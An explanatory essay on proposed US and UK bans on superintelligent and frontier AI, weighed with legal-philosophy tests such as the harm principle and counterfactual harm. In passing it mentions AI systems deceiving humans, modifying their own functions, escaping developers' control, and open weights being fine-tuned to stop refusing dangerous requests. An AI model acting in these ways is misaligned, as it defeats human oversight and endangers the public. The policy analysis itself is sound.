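# Justifying a legal ban on frontier AI development or open release against the ban's own harms

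## What a ban on frontier AI would forbid

A ban on frontier AI is a law that makes it a crime to build the most capable artificial intelligence systems, or to publish them for others to use. For some years the idea appeared mainly in open letters. In September 2026, members of the United States Congress and the British Parliament introduced bills against *superintelligence*, AI that surpasses human cognitive ability in most fields. In *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*, Perrigo (2026) linked both bills to a growing fear that powerful systems will escape human control. Opponents reply that a ban would cause harms of its own, including delayed medicine and lost income, and that the forbidden work might move elsewhere.

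### Training, weights and compute

A current AI model consists of a very long list of numbers, called *weights*, and a much shorter program that calculates with them. Developers find the weights by *training* the model. A computer runs the model on an example, measures how far the output is from the desired one, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeats the process an immense number of times. Developers then discover what the model can do largely by testing it. This complicates drafting a ban, because a company that starts a training run cannot be certain whether the resulting model will be legal.

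A *frontier model* is one of the most capable AI models in existence at a given time. The leading American companies mostly keep the weights of their best models on computers they control and sell access over the internet, so they can watch for misuse, change the model or switch it off. In an *open release*, the developer instead publishes the weights for anyone to download. Anyone who has them can run the model in private and alter it, for instance by training it further until it no longer refuses dangerous requests. Nobody can undo an open release. The Society for Computers & Law reports in *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill* that British MPs who took evidence on AI safety in 2026 heard that developers cannot reliably recall some models once copies have spread.

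Nobody knows a model's abilities before it exists, so lawmakers who want to draw a line in advance tend to use a *compute threshold*, a legal line set at a certain number of operations (additions, multiplications and the like) used to train a model. A common choice is 10^25 operations, which would take a chip performing 10^15 operations a second more than 300 years, or ten thousand such chips running at full speed less than twelve days. A company can calculate the total before training starts, and an inspector can estimate it from the number of chips and how long they ran. But computation is only a proxy for ability. Developers keep finding ways to get more out of the same number of operations, so a fixed threshold allows increasingly capable models over time.

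### Four kinds of ban

Press reports often run the proposals together, but they would make different acts illegal.

One proposal is a permanent ban on superintelligence. It targets a result and in principle allows everything short of it. The ban is permanent in the sense that it has no built-in end. Landes pointed out in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* that Congress would have to pass another law to lift it. A 2025 statement, whose backers included the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, called for a slightly different prohibition, one "not lifted before there is broad scientific consensus" that developers can build superintelligence safely, along with strong public support. A ban with conditions for ending it is strictly a pause, though this one could last a very long time.

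A pause on training above a threshold restricts models by scale, whatever their purpose, so it would stop a giant model meant for drug research and miss a small but dangerous one. The best-known early version is the 2023 open letter, which asked AI companies to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months, and called on governments to impose a moratorium if the companies did not act quickly. *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026), a guide to another American bill, quotes both the letter and the 2025 statement in support of a halt to new data centres, which would be a cruder way to achieve the same end.

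A ban on publishing weights leaves training legal, so a company could build as powerful a model as it liked and sell access to it, as long as it kept the weights private. The American campaign against Chinese open models aims at this kind of restriction. A release ban would most affect people who rely on downloaded models, such as university researchers, small firms, and users who do not want their data on somebody else's servers. It also has to come early to do any good, because a legislature cannot recall weights that people have already copied, though it can repeal a ban that turns out to be a mistake.

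The fullest draft of an international treaty comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research organisation that has long warned of human extinction from AI. Its paper, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), proposes that states halt dangerous advances in AI until the work can go ahead without catastrophic risk, while people keep the safe applications they have now. A treaty binds governments, and each government must then make its own companies comply. A treaty therefore complements a national ban, because it aims to stop the forbidden work from moving abroad.

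### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

The main American proposal, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, combines a permanent ban with a pause and would make a treaty the aim of US policy. Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, announced it on 3 September 2026. Sanders introduced it in the Senate on 23 September as S. 5493, and Casar introduced the House version, H.R. 10538, the next day.

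Sanders and Casar's bill defines superintelligence as AI that either exceeds human cognitive performance across most domains or is capable enough to destroy or disempower humanity, which includes overthrowing the federal government. This description comes from a release that Sanders's office issued the day the bill was introduced, which the Orlando Advocate reprinted as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*.

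*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a one-page summary that Sanders and Casar had published three weeks earlier, set a lower threshold. It counted a system as superintelligent if it could "match or exceed" people across "a broad range" of domains or tasks, or if someone could easily modify it to do so. "Undermining" the US government was enough to meet the second part of the definition. Axios reported in *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* that OpenAI released a model named Astra on the day of the announcement, and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it could be powerful enough to qualify as artificial general intelligence, roughly AI as capable as a human being. The change from "match" to "exceed" matters because a prosecutor could have argued under the first wording that Astra, a product already on the market, was banned, and that argument is harder to make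 under the second.

The bill as introduced also outlaws any system with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", meaning a trait that "could lead to" superintelligence. The first of the six traits it lists is the capacity to automate AI research or greatly speed it up. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that others include the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions. The bill's one-page summary did not list these traits and only described a new agency that would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities. The introduced text bars anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with even one of the six traits, including for use inside the company that made it.

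Del Schlangen, a critic of the bill, argued in the libertarian magazine Reason that this clause would outlaw today's frontier models (*Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI*, 2026). The evidence is the sponsors' press release, which warned that current models can already automate research and hack into computers. A press release does not settle how a court would read the statute, and "capacity to automate" is open to interpretation. But Schlangen seems to be right about the text's general meaning. Casar said that the bill would "immediately halt" dangerous capabilities short of superintelligence, such as AI developing new AI. According to Roll Call, Casar also told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI systems. Both statements can be true if the systems it leaves alone are the weaker ones.

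The sponsors' summaries contain no separate rule on published weights, but the word "possess" would also affect open release. If a published model showed one of the six traits, everyone who had downloaded it would possess a forbidden model.

The bill would separately pause work on "advanced" AI, which it defines by training compute rather than by a list of traits. In the House version, the term generally means a system whose training took at least 10^25 operations, a threshold that the head of a new cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence would adjust every year. During the pause, according to the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a covered system (fine-tuning is a shorter round of extra training for a particular purpose) or deploy one that was still unreleased. The pause would end when the department was fully staffed and had written its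 safety rules. Companies would then submit plans to the department before developing advanced AI and would need its approval before releasing it to the public.

The bill's pause could be lifted once a government office was working, whereas the 2025 statement's condition was scientific agreement that superintelligence would be safe. A keen administration might therefore lift the pause within a year or two, even if no one had solved a technical problem. A hostile or slow administration could prolong it indefinitely by leaving posts empty.

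A person who breaks certain provisions of the bill, even recklessly, could face a fine and up to 20 years in prison, a term the sponsors compare to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Recklessness roughly means knowing of a serious risk and taking it anyway, so a prosecutor would not have to show that an engineer *wanted* to build superintelligence. Some offenders could also be excluded from the AI industry for ten years. Companies could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* describes as a legal action that forces a company to dissolve, cancels its charter and permanently ends its business.

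Neither version has become law. The Senate bill is with the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation, and the House bill is with the Committee on Oversight and Government Reform. When the proposal was introduced, the Los Angeles Times, in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, judged it unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. Democrats won both chambers in the November midterms, and Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona Democrat and one of the original House sponsors, then called for the pause and the ban to top the party's agenda "on day 1". Casar has suggested a narrower "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and build better AI systems. Asked how that would work, Casar referred to the original bill, which, as Schlangen noted, uses that term only once and does not define it.

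On 30 November Casar renewed the call for a full ban in response to an essay by Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic. Amodei wants legislation to slow frontier AI development but considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", as Common Dreams reported in *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. Several rival bills would also stop short of a ban. Bills lapse when a Congress ends, so Sanders and Casar will have to start again after this one ends in early January 2027. President Donald Trump, who opposes strict regulation of AI, can veto any bill the new Congress passes.

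### The British bill

On 8 September 2026 Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced a bill to ban developing, deploying or operating superintelligence in the United Kingdom. More than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to back it, but the government declined, as Stan (2026) reported in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*. Bills from individual MPs seldom become law without government support, and the law firm Pinsent Masons did not expect this one to be an exception (*Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*). At the end of November Burnham called for international agreement that humans must keep control of AI. The four "guardrails" in 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* cover control, openness about risks, independent checks and public benefit, but do not include a ban on superintelligence.

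The *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, written by the campaign group ControlAI, defines a system as superintelligent if it can cause serious damage to national security because it is able to subvert or get around the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. A narrow system that is exceptionally good at hacking might qualify, while a machine that is brilliant at mathematics might not. Unlike the American bill, it makes no comparison with human intelligence and sets no fixed compute threshold, though it requires ministers to monitor computing power. Individuals could go to prison for life, and companies could pay up to £18 million or 10 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. The same penalties apply to anyone who intentionally sets AI systems to do AI research with "material autonomy", meaning without a person specifying or approving each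 important stage beforehand. On conviction, the court would order the weights destroyed unless it needed them as evidence.

Under the draft, a person accused of deliberately developing superintelligence could not argue in defence that the work was "intended to produce benefits of any kind", so seeking a cancer drug would be no more of a defence than seeking money. Ministers would have to consider less restrictive measures before issuing an emergency order against a particular company, but the central offence contains no such test. If anyone is to weigh the good that the work might do, Parliament has to do so before it passes the law, because a jury would not.

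### Harm on both sides

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF 2026), a Washington think tank, called the American bill a profound mistake, arguing that more capable AI could speed up medical breakthroughs and scientific research, raise productivity and lower costs for families. The sponsors of the bans accept part of this argument. Casar spoke warmly of medical breakthroughs when presenting the bill. Sobel told the House of Commons that AI promises vast benefits for science, medicine and prosperity, but argued that superintelligence is a different matter.

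The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee estimated in *Guardrails for growth* (2026) that AI could make the British economy up to £400 billion larger after ten years. That estimate is for AI in general, so a ban that left existing models in use would forfeit only some of the gain. How much depends on what the ban covers, which makes the wording of the precursor clause very important. The bans would also harm some people more directly, such as an engineer sent to prison or the staff and customers of a dissolved company.

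Showing that frontier AI is dangerous is not enough to justify a ban, because a ban causes some harm as well as preventing some. Even if everything the ban's supporters fear about frontier AI is true, a ban might only move the danger to another country, or a milder law might remove it with less harm.

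## When a moral dispute justifies a legal ban

Many wrongs are not crimes. Few people would want the police to deal with someone who betrays a friend or tells a cruel lie. So a person who has shown that building frontier AI is immoral still has to show that the state may punish people for building it. Philosophers of law have argued about this second step since the nineteenth century, mostly with sex, drugs and dangerous driving in mind, and much of their work applies to AI.

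### Harm to others

The most famous answer is John Stuart Mill's *harm principle*, from *On Liberty* (1859), under which society may use force against a person only to prevent harm to other people. In *Introduction*, the opening chapter of a book on the legal enforcement of morality, Wall (2023) points out that this principle excludes two other grounds for a law. One is paternalism, or coercing people for their own good, as when a state fines motorcyclists who ride without a helmet. The other is legal moralism, or forbidding an act simply because it is immoral. Mill's principle requires the state to leave alone any act that harms nobody else, but it does not imply that the state should forbid every act that harms someone.

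In the 1980s the American philosopher Joel Feinberg wrote a version of the harm principle that a legislator could apply. It holds that there is always a good reason for a criminal law if the law would probably be effective in preventing harm to people other than those it restrains, and if probably no other means would be equally effective without doing more damage to other values. Feinberg began from a presumption in favour of liberty, so whoever wants a ban has to argue for it. James Edwards, in *Harm Principles* (2014), describes the principle as one way to rebut that presumption.

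Feinberg also narrowed "harm" to mean a setback to someone's interests that results from another person's wrongful act, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Limits of Law* explains. A shopkeeper whose rival sells a better product may be ruined, but has not suffered harm in this sense, because the rival did nothing wrong. The same seems true of a translator who loses work to a better AI model. A campaigner who expects frontier AI to kill people can therefore use Feinberg's principle to argue for a ban, but one who wants a ban only to protect jobs needs a different principle.

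Under Feinberg's test, the losses a ban causes count as costs to other values, but the wording leaves two gaps. First, the test only compares one means with another, so it does not address whether the best available means does too much harm. Feinberg could leave that out because a good reason for a law may still be outweighed by stronger reasons against it. Second, the test compares only means that are *equally* effective. Suppose a ban would cut the chance of a catastrophe by 90 percent, and a licensing system would cut it by 85 percent with a tenth of the losses. Licensing is not equally effective, so the ban passes the test. Most people would still want to know whether the extra five percentage points justify the greater losses.

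### How likely and how bad

Supporters of a ban claim only that a frontier model might kill people. Feinberg proposed judging risky conduct by weighing the gravity and probability of the possible harm against the value of the conduct. On his view, the state may intervene at a lower probability when the harm would be graver, and people should accept more risk when the conduct is more valuable.

In *Crimes, Harms, and Wrongs* (2011), which Ferzan reviews in *Prevention, Wrongdoing, and the Harm Principle's Breaking Point* (2013), the criminal-law theorists Andrew Simester and Andreas von Hirsch divide this kind of weighing into three steps. A legislator first considers how grave and how likely the eventual harm is, then weighs it against the social value of the conduct and how much a ban would intrude on people's choices. Finally, certain rights, such as privacy and free expression, can block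 the law whatever the result of that weighing. This last step could matter more for open release than for training, because someone who publishes model weights can argue that publishing is a form of expression.

The simplest way to combine gravity and probability is to multiply them. A one-in-a-thousand chance of killing a million people comes to an expected 1,000 deaths. This method is hard to apply to human extinction. With about eight billion people alive, a one-in-a-million chance of extinction already comes to 8,000 expected deaths, and almost anyone can think of a scenario with that probability. The same method can also count against a ban. If there is a small chance that a future model would lead to a cure for a common cancer, a ban carries a large expected loss too. Feinberg's rule identifies what a legislator should weigh, and it works well for fireworks or dangerous dogs, where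 insurers and hospitals have records. With frontier AI, the answer depends almost entirely on which probability the legislator believes.

Simester and von Hirsch objected instead that the weighing treats liberty as one more consideration and gives no guidance on how much it should count.

### The drink-driving limit and the compute threshold

A compute threshold also covers training runs that threaten nobody. Whether the state may punish people for harmless acts depends on how we interpret the harm principle. Duff and Marshall (2015), in *‘Abstract Endangerment’, Two Harm Principles, and Two Routes to Criminalisation*, argue that Mill, Feinberg and many later writers conflated two principles. Under the *harmful conduct principle*, the state has good reason to criminalise an act if the act wrongfully causes harm or creates a danger of it. Under the *harm prevention principle*, there is good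 reason to regulate an act if doing so would efficiently prevent harm, even if not every instance of the act is harmful.

Their main example is drink-driving. English law makes it a crime to drive while unfit through drink, and separately to drive with more than a set amount of alcohol in the body. Many drivers over the limit are impaired. Others are not impaired but do not know it, and they gamble with other people's lives, like someone who takes a blind bend on the wrong side of the road and happens to meet nobody. A few drivers know that this much alcohol does not affect them, perhaps because they have taken tests. They endanger no one, so the harmful conduct principle gives no reason to convict them.

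The harm prevention principle gives the state a reason to punish even safe speeding, though indirectly. The state wants fewer deaths on the roads and sees that a fixed speed limit would achieve this better than relying on drivers' judgment. If the limit works and its burden is reasonable, citizens have a duty to obey it, including those who could safely ignore it. A driver who breaks it wrongs the citizens who obey it, which gives the state a reason to punish the driver. Duff and Marshall stress that this is only a reason, and a fine outside the criminal law might still be the better response.

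A compute threshold fits this second route because, like the alcohol limit, it is a measurable proxy for a danger that is hard to judge in advance. Duff and Marshall refuse an exception for drivers who can safely exceed the limit because overconfident people would be the first to claim it. The same reasoning applies to AI companies, which have a strong financial incentive to believe their next model is safe. The harmful conduct principle may also cover some training runs above the threshold, since a developer who cannot tell beforehand what a model will be able to do is in the position of the driver on the blind bend. But that argument works only if the risk is unreasonable to take, which the two sides dispute.

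The comparison with drink-driving is weakest on the burden placed on those restrained. Duff and Marshall require a regulation to be reasonable even for people it restrains unnecessarily. A driver who obeys the alcohol limit can take a taxi tonight and drive tomorrow. A company that may not train a new model loses the core of its business during the pause. The drink-driving argument therefore more strongly supports a threshold that triggers an inspection than one that stops the work. Duff and Marshall also consider letting drivers earn an exemption by passing an advanced test, which for AI would amount to a licence.

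Penalties raise a related difficulty. The German criminal code, which Duff and Marshall cite, sets a maximum of one year in prison for driving while unfit through drink and five years if the driver endangers someone. Sanders and Casar's bill would allow up to 20 years. Duff and Marshall hold that a court sentencing someone for breaking the alcohol limit should not assume the driver was impaired unless the prosecution has proved it. By the same reasoning, a court should not sentence an engineer who crossed a compute threshold as if the engineer had built a superintelligence.

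Ferzan doubts that the state may punish people known to be exceptions to a rule. Simester and von Hirsch argue that legislators must choose between a law that prohibits too much and one that prohibits too little. Ferzan answers that the state could also convict more guilty people by lowering the standard of proof, and nobody thinks this would justify convicting the innocent. Even if a broad rule is the best one available, a court can make an exception for someone who plainly did nothing dangerous, such as a driver who runs a red light on an empty road at noon. Ferzan accepts that driving at 100 miles an hour among other cars is different, because it undermines the speed limit for everyone even if the driver is skilled enough to do it safely. An AI company that openly broke a training pause would probably be more like the speeding driver, because its rivals would see that the rule no longer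 protected them from being overtaken, and some would start training too.

### Acts that are wrong only because the law forbids them

These arguments rest on a widely held view that the state may make an act a crime only if the act is morally wrong. Simester and von Hirsch (2002), in *Rethinking the Offense Principle*, give the usual reason, that punishment expresses censure. Unlike a parking charge, which only costs money, a criminal conviction is a declaration that the person did wrong, and it is false if they did not.

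Many modern crimes seem to fail this requirement. Lee and Sarch, in *The Moral Prerequisites of the Criminal Law*, describe Rhea, an expert chemist who disposes of a dangerous waste product safely but never applies for the permit because she is impatient with paperwork. Under the American statute they use, she could go to prison for up to five years. Lawyers call such an offence *malum prohibitum*, wrong because prohibited, as opposed to *malum in se*, wrong in itself.

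R. A. Duff's answer is that the wrong must exist before the *criminal* law applies but need not exist before all law. Duff's example in *Towards a Modest Legal Moralism* is tax. Nobody can wrongly fail to pay a tax that does not exist, but once a fair tax system is in place, evading tax breaches a civic duty, and the state may then make the breach a crime. On this view, Rhea's offence depends on whether the permit system is well designed and makes reasonable demands, and the offence of training a model above a threshold would depend on the same conditions.

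The philosopher Victor Tadros has a counterexample that closely resembles an AI race. Suppose many people carry knives, so others may permissibly carry one in self-defence. A mild regulation would change too few people's behaviour, but a criminal law would get most people to stop carrying knives, and then nobody would need one for protection. In this case, the criminal law itself makes carrying a knife wrong. Duff replies that carrying one becomes a presumptive wrong as soon as any binding regulation forbids it, and that the law can allow a defence for someone who really needs the knife.

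An AI company may likewise believe that frontier models are dangerous but train them anyway because it believes a more careless rival would otherwise do so first. If that excuse is sound today, a ban that stopped the company's rivals would remove it, though much of the excuse would remain if the ban stopped only domestic rivals. Whether it is wrong to break the ban can therefore depend on how well the ban works.

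The law may also punish one act in place of another that is harder to detect. Lee and Sarch call the first act a proxy crime. American law requires traders to report cash payments above $10,000 because large unreported payments are a sign of money laundering. Splitting a payment into smaller ones to stay below that line is a separate offence. A compute threshold would probably need a similar rule against splitting one training run into several.

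Lee and Sarch are more critical of section 57 of Britain's Terrorism Act 2000, which makes it a crime to possess an article in circumstances that raise a reasonable suspicion of a terrorist purpose, with up to 15 years in prison. A mother who lends tools to a son with shady friends could commit this crime without having a terrorist purpose herself. The possession clause in Sanders and Casar's bill could likewise apply to a student who had downloaded a published model for a class.

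Douglas Husak, an American philosopher who thinks that modern states make far too many things crimes, set out stricter limits in *Overcriminalization*. A criminal law must target a harm or evil that is more than trivial, the conduct must be wrongful, and offenders must deserve the punishment. The law must also directly advance a substantial state interest and reach no further than it needs to. For offences like drink-driving, Husak adds that more than half of the people who commit them must cause harm or create an unjustified risk. To meet this demanding test, supporters of a compute threshold would have to show that most training runs above it are unjustifiably risky, which would become steadily harder if the threshold stayed fixed while ordinary commercial models grew past it. Duff and Marshall, however, would accept a limit that mostly catches people who are no danger, if the possible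 harm is bad enough and the loss of liberty small enough.

### Immorality as a reason for a law

Some objections to frontier AI have little to do with harm. A person might think it wrong to create a successor to humanity, even a kind one. Justifying a legal ban on that basis requires the stronger form of legal moralism, which holds that the wrongness of an act is itself a reason to forbid it.

Patrick Devlin, a British judge, argued in *The Enforcement of Morals* (1965) that a shared morality holds a society together and that the society will fall apart if the law does not protect it. Feinberg reports in *Hard Cases for the Harm Principle* that Devlin compared vice to treason and held that suppressing vice is as much the law's business as suppressing subversive activities. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart replied that Devlin had confused a change in a society's morality with the society's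 destruction. Every society needs some rules, such as those against violence and fraud, but it can survive changes to much of the rest of its morality. Devlin offered no evidence of societies that had collapsed for lack of moral enforcement, and few philosophers now defend this part of his argument.

Even if Devlin was right, his view would not help much with AI. He counted something as part of a society's morality only if 12 people chosen at random could be expected to all agree on it after discussion. Superintelligence is too new, and opinions about it too divided, for any view of it to pass this test.

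Later legal moralists appealed to what is actually wrong rather than to common beliefs about it. Michael Moore holds that every moral wrong, even treachery between friends, gives the state some reason to punish, though the value of liberty usually outweighs that reason. Duff thinks that only *public* wrongs, those that properly concern all citizens, give the state any reason to punish. That limit would not protect an AI company whose work endangered strangers, because this is clearly a public wrong.

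The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that legal moralists, too, count a law's own bad effects as reasons against it. One such effect is the *crime tariff*. When people will pay for something whether or not it is legal, a ban raises the price and attracts suppliers who are willing to break the law. Devlin, who seems to have thought abortion wrong, still conceded that illegal abortions were dangerous largely because the law had left them to unskilled practitioners. A ban on frontier AI would raise the same worry if it moved the work from large companies that inspectors can visit to secret projects with weaker precautions.

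### Answering for other people's choices

If a developer publishes a model's weights and a year later a stranger uses them to attack a hospital's computers, the attack is a *remote harm*, one that follows from an act only through further choices, often by other people. Von Hirsch also applied the term to alcohol limits and to pollution that does damage only when many people contribute. He asked when it is fair to hold one person responsible for what another does. Having made the other person's act more likely cannot be enough, because people have a right to be treated as separate agents who answer for their own choices.

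According to Ferzan, Simester and von Hirsch answer that the first person must have been involved in the second person's wrongdoing in a way that makes it partly the first person's own. Urging someone to commit a crime or advising them on how to do it qualifies, but merely setting an example that others copy does not. When someone supplies a product, Simester and von Hirsch consider its core function. A military flamethrower, unlike a car, has no legitimate uses, so someone who supplies one takes part in what the buyer does with it. In borderline cases, they think the law should also require that the supplier intended a criminal use.

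By this test, a general-purpose AI model is more like a car, and its developer would not be responsible for the attack on the hospital. A model trained specifically to write malicious software would be more like the flamethrower. The test would therefore permit a narrow ban on publishing models built for attack, but not a general ban on publishing capable ones.

Ferzan thinks the core-function test is too lenient and borrows two examples from Moore. Nobody is entitled to send a jogger across Central Park at night to fetch a pack of cigarettes, or to stack flax beside a railway whose engines are known to throw sparks. The danger comes from other people's choices in the first example and from a machine in the second, but Ferzan sees no reason why only the machine should count. For Ferzan, the question is whether the person had a good enough reason to create the risk. This seems the better view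 for open release, where the developer knows that some of the many thousands of downloaders will have bad intentions. But it is less simple than the core-function test because it again requires weighing gravity, probability and value, and Ferzan admits that it moves the problem without solving it.

Duff and Marshall argue that citizens probably have some duty not to make it easy for others to do harm, for example by leaving a loaded gun in a car, but that nobody can say exactly how far this duty goes. In their view, a sensible legislator therefore writes specific rules about who may own a gun and how to store it, and punishes people who break them. If the same approach worked for model weights, the state would not have to prove that a developer shared the blame for a particular attack.

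A company can train a frontier model and then decide not to release it. Simester and von Hirsch object to laws that forbid a harmless act only because the same person might later be tempted into a harmful one, since such laws treat adults like children who cannot control themselves. This objection would count against a ban on training if a model were dangerous only after its release. It no longer applies if the model is dangerous before then, because thieves may steal the weights or the system may escape its developers' control.

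The harm is also less remote when a system escapes control. Von Hirsch worried about shifting blame from one responsible person to another. Duff and Marshall observe that blame does not shift so easily when the one who intervenes is not responsible, such as a young child who finds the gun. Unless an AI system is a responsible agent, its developers would answer for what it does much more directly than for what a stranger does with a downloaded copy. On this point, a ban on training has a stronger basis than a ban on release if loss of control is a real danger.

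### Grounds that people can reasonably reject

Well-informed people disagree about whether frontier AI is likely to cause a catastrophe. According to one influential line of thought, this disagreement alone could make a ban illegitimate. The philosopher John Rawls held that when the most basic questions of justice are at stake, citizens should justify laws to one another with reasons that all reasonable people could accept, rather than with a religious or moral doctrine that only some of them share. Cornell's *Abortion Whose Right* summarises a similar argument by the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson, who held that because there is no compelling case that a fetus has a right to life, it is not reasonable for the law to impose that belief on women. An AI company could likewise argue that there is no compelling case that its next model will be catastrophic, so the state may not stop its work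 on the basis of that belief.

Rawls's "burdens of judgment", the reasons why sensible people go on disagreeing, include disputes over what counts as evidence and how much weight to give it. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe from AI at one in ten and someone who puts it at one in ten thousand may both be reasonable. So for Rawls, it would not be enough to distinguish abortion from AI by calling the first a dispute about values and the second a dispute about facts.

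The parallel fails for a different reason, which is that people in the abortion debate disagree about whether the fetus has a right to life, while everyone agrees that the neighbours of an AI laboratory have one. A neighbour can therefore use the company's own argument against it, objecting that the company is endangering other people based on a low estimate of the risk that those people reasonably reject. If reasonable rejection were a veto, both sides would have one, yet the law has to either allow the work or forbid it. The company might answer that state force needs a justification that private conduct does not. That is true of conduct that affects only the people who choose it, but even Mill allowed society to step in once other people are at risk.

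Disagreement about a risk can be a reason to have a law. Duff and Marshall justify a fixed alcohol limit partly on the grounds that careful, well-meaning drivers disagree about how much it is safe to drink. If each driver acted on their own estimate, the most optimistic would determine how much danger everyone faced. The same would be true if AI companies each decided for themselves what was safe to build.

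The argument from reasonable disagreement still has some force where the dispute is about values. Two people who agree that the chance of catastrophe is one percent may disagree about whether that is enough to justify prison sentences. Some arguments for a ban also depend on the value of the vast number of people who might be born over the coming millennia if humanity survives. Many reasonable people deny any duty to bring future people into existence, so a law based on such a duty would impose a contested doctrine on them, while a law based on the danger to people now alive would not.

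Critics of Rawls add that the effect of his requirement depends on who counts as reasonable. If everyone does, hardly any law will meet the requirement, and if only people who accept good arguments do, it demands nothing beyond a good argument. The term is open to abuse in the AI debate, because each side can easily dismiss the other as unreasonable. It is therefore safest to ask only that a government publish its evidence for a ban and rely on values that the ban's opponents share.

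### Conditions for a justified ban

A ban on training or on open release has to meet six conditions:

1. It would probably prevent serious and wrongful harm to other people, compared with what would happen without it.
2. The harm it prevents, allowing for how likely that harm is, outweighs the value of what it forbids and the harm it does itself.
3. No less restrictive rule would protect people equally well. This is the *necessity condition*. If a milder rule would protect them almost as well, the extra safety must be worth the extra cost.
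4. Breaking it is wrong, either because the act is dangerous or because the act breaches a regulation whose burden is reasonable even for people who pose no danger. The punishment fits the wrong that the court has proved.
5. If the harm would come about through someone else's choice, there is a good reason to hold the first person responsible for it.
6. The case for it rests on public evidence and on values that the people it restrains can reasonably be asked to accept.

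## How to count the harm a ban prevents and the harm it does

Most effects of a ban on frontier AI, good or bad, are things that do not happen, such as an attack nobody carries out or a drug nobody discovers. To count them, a lawmaker has to compare the world with the ban to the *baseline*, the world as it would have been without it. Philosophers use the same kind of comparison to define harm, and have found cases where it gives strange answers. Several of those cases closely resemble the arguments over AI.

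### Harm as a comparison

According to the *counterfactual comparative account*, an event harms a person if it makes their life go worse, on the whole, than it would otherwise have gone. How much worse it goes is the *counterfactual harm*. Carlson, a critic of the account, thinks it is probably the most widely held account of harm. Hanna (2015), in *Harm*, makes the comparison more exact by looking at the closest possible world in which the event does not occur and checking whether the person is better off there.

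If a driver breaks a cyclist's leg, the harm is the difference between the cyclist's life with the injury and the life they would have had if the driver had braked. If a criminal uses a newly published AI model to empty a pensioner's bank account, and could not have done so without it, the loss of those savings is a harm of publishing the model.

Counterfactual harm includes losses such as the translator's lost income, which Feinberg's definition leaves out because nobody did wrong. Someone adding up the effects of a ban has to count these losses too.

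### A formula for harm

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, turned the comparison into a formula that a computer could use. They start by choosing a *default action* to compare with, such as giving a patient a placebo. In its simplest form, the formula is:

harm = Σ p × max(0, v − u)

Here *p* is the probability of a case, *u* is how well off the person is in that case, and *v* is how well off they would have been in the same case under the default action. The "max" means a case counts only if the person would have done better under the default. Σ means adding up all the cases. Swapping *u* and *v* gives the benefit.

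Their example is a disease that kills half the people who get it. One treatment cures 60 percent of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom then die. Another cures 80 percent and kills the other 20 percent. With either treatment, 80 percent of patients survive.

Survival counts as 1 and death as 0, and the default is no treatment. The first treatment has a benefit of 0.3 and does no harm, because everyone who dies after it would have died anyway. The second kills 20 percent of patients, half of whom would have recovered on their own, so its harm is 0.2 × 0.5 × (1 − 0) = 0.1. It also cures 80 percent of the half who would have died, so its benefit is 0.4. Benefit minus harm is 0.3 for both treatments, and Richens and colleagues prove that this difference always equals the total improvement over the default.

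Richens and colleagues say that doctors systematically prefer the treatment that never kills a patient who would have lived, although a doctor who cared only about the total would have no preference. Their formula can reflect this if we subtract an extra amount for each unit of harm. With an extra weight of 1, the first treatment still scores 0.3 and the second drops to 0.2. Similarly, if two AI laws save equally many lives overall but one causes the deaths of some people who would otherwise have survived, a lawmaker might prefer the other.

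Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *Quantifying Harm*, get different numbers for the same treatments. They compare the outcome with a *default utility*, the standard level of well-being for that person in that situation. An act harms someone if it causes them to end up below that level when an alternative would have left them better off. They use being cured as the standard because an effective cure exists. They count a death after the first treatment as harm whenever the second would have saved the patient, which happens in 0.2 × 0.8 = 16 percent of cases. They count every death from the second treatment as harm.

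| | First treatment | Second treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who die | 20% | 20% |
| Patients harmed, by the method of Richens and colleagues | 0% | 10% |
| Patients harmed, by the method of Beckers and colleagues | 16% | 20% |

Beckers and colleagues object that if no treatment is the default, a doctor who refuses to treat anyone harms nobody. The same objection applies to the common defence that an AI ban cannot hurt anyone because it only keeps things as they are, since by that reasoning a ban on all medical research would also be harmless.

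### When someone else would have caused the same harm

Suppose Batman drops dead of a heart attack, and a millisecond later his body is hit by a flaming cannonball that would have killed him had he still been alive. The heart attack did not make his life go worse than it would have gone otherwise, so the counterfactual account implies that it did not harm him. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern's *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022) takes this example from the philosopher Ben Bradley, who considers such cases a very serious problem for the account. Philosophers call the problem *preemption*, because one cause acts before another can produce the same effect.

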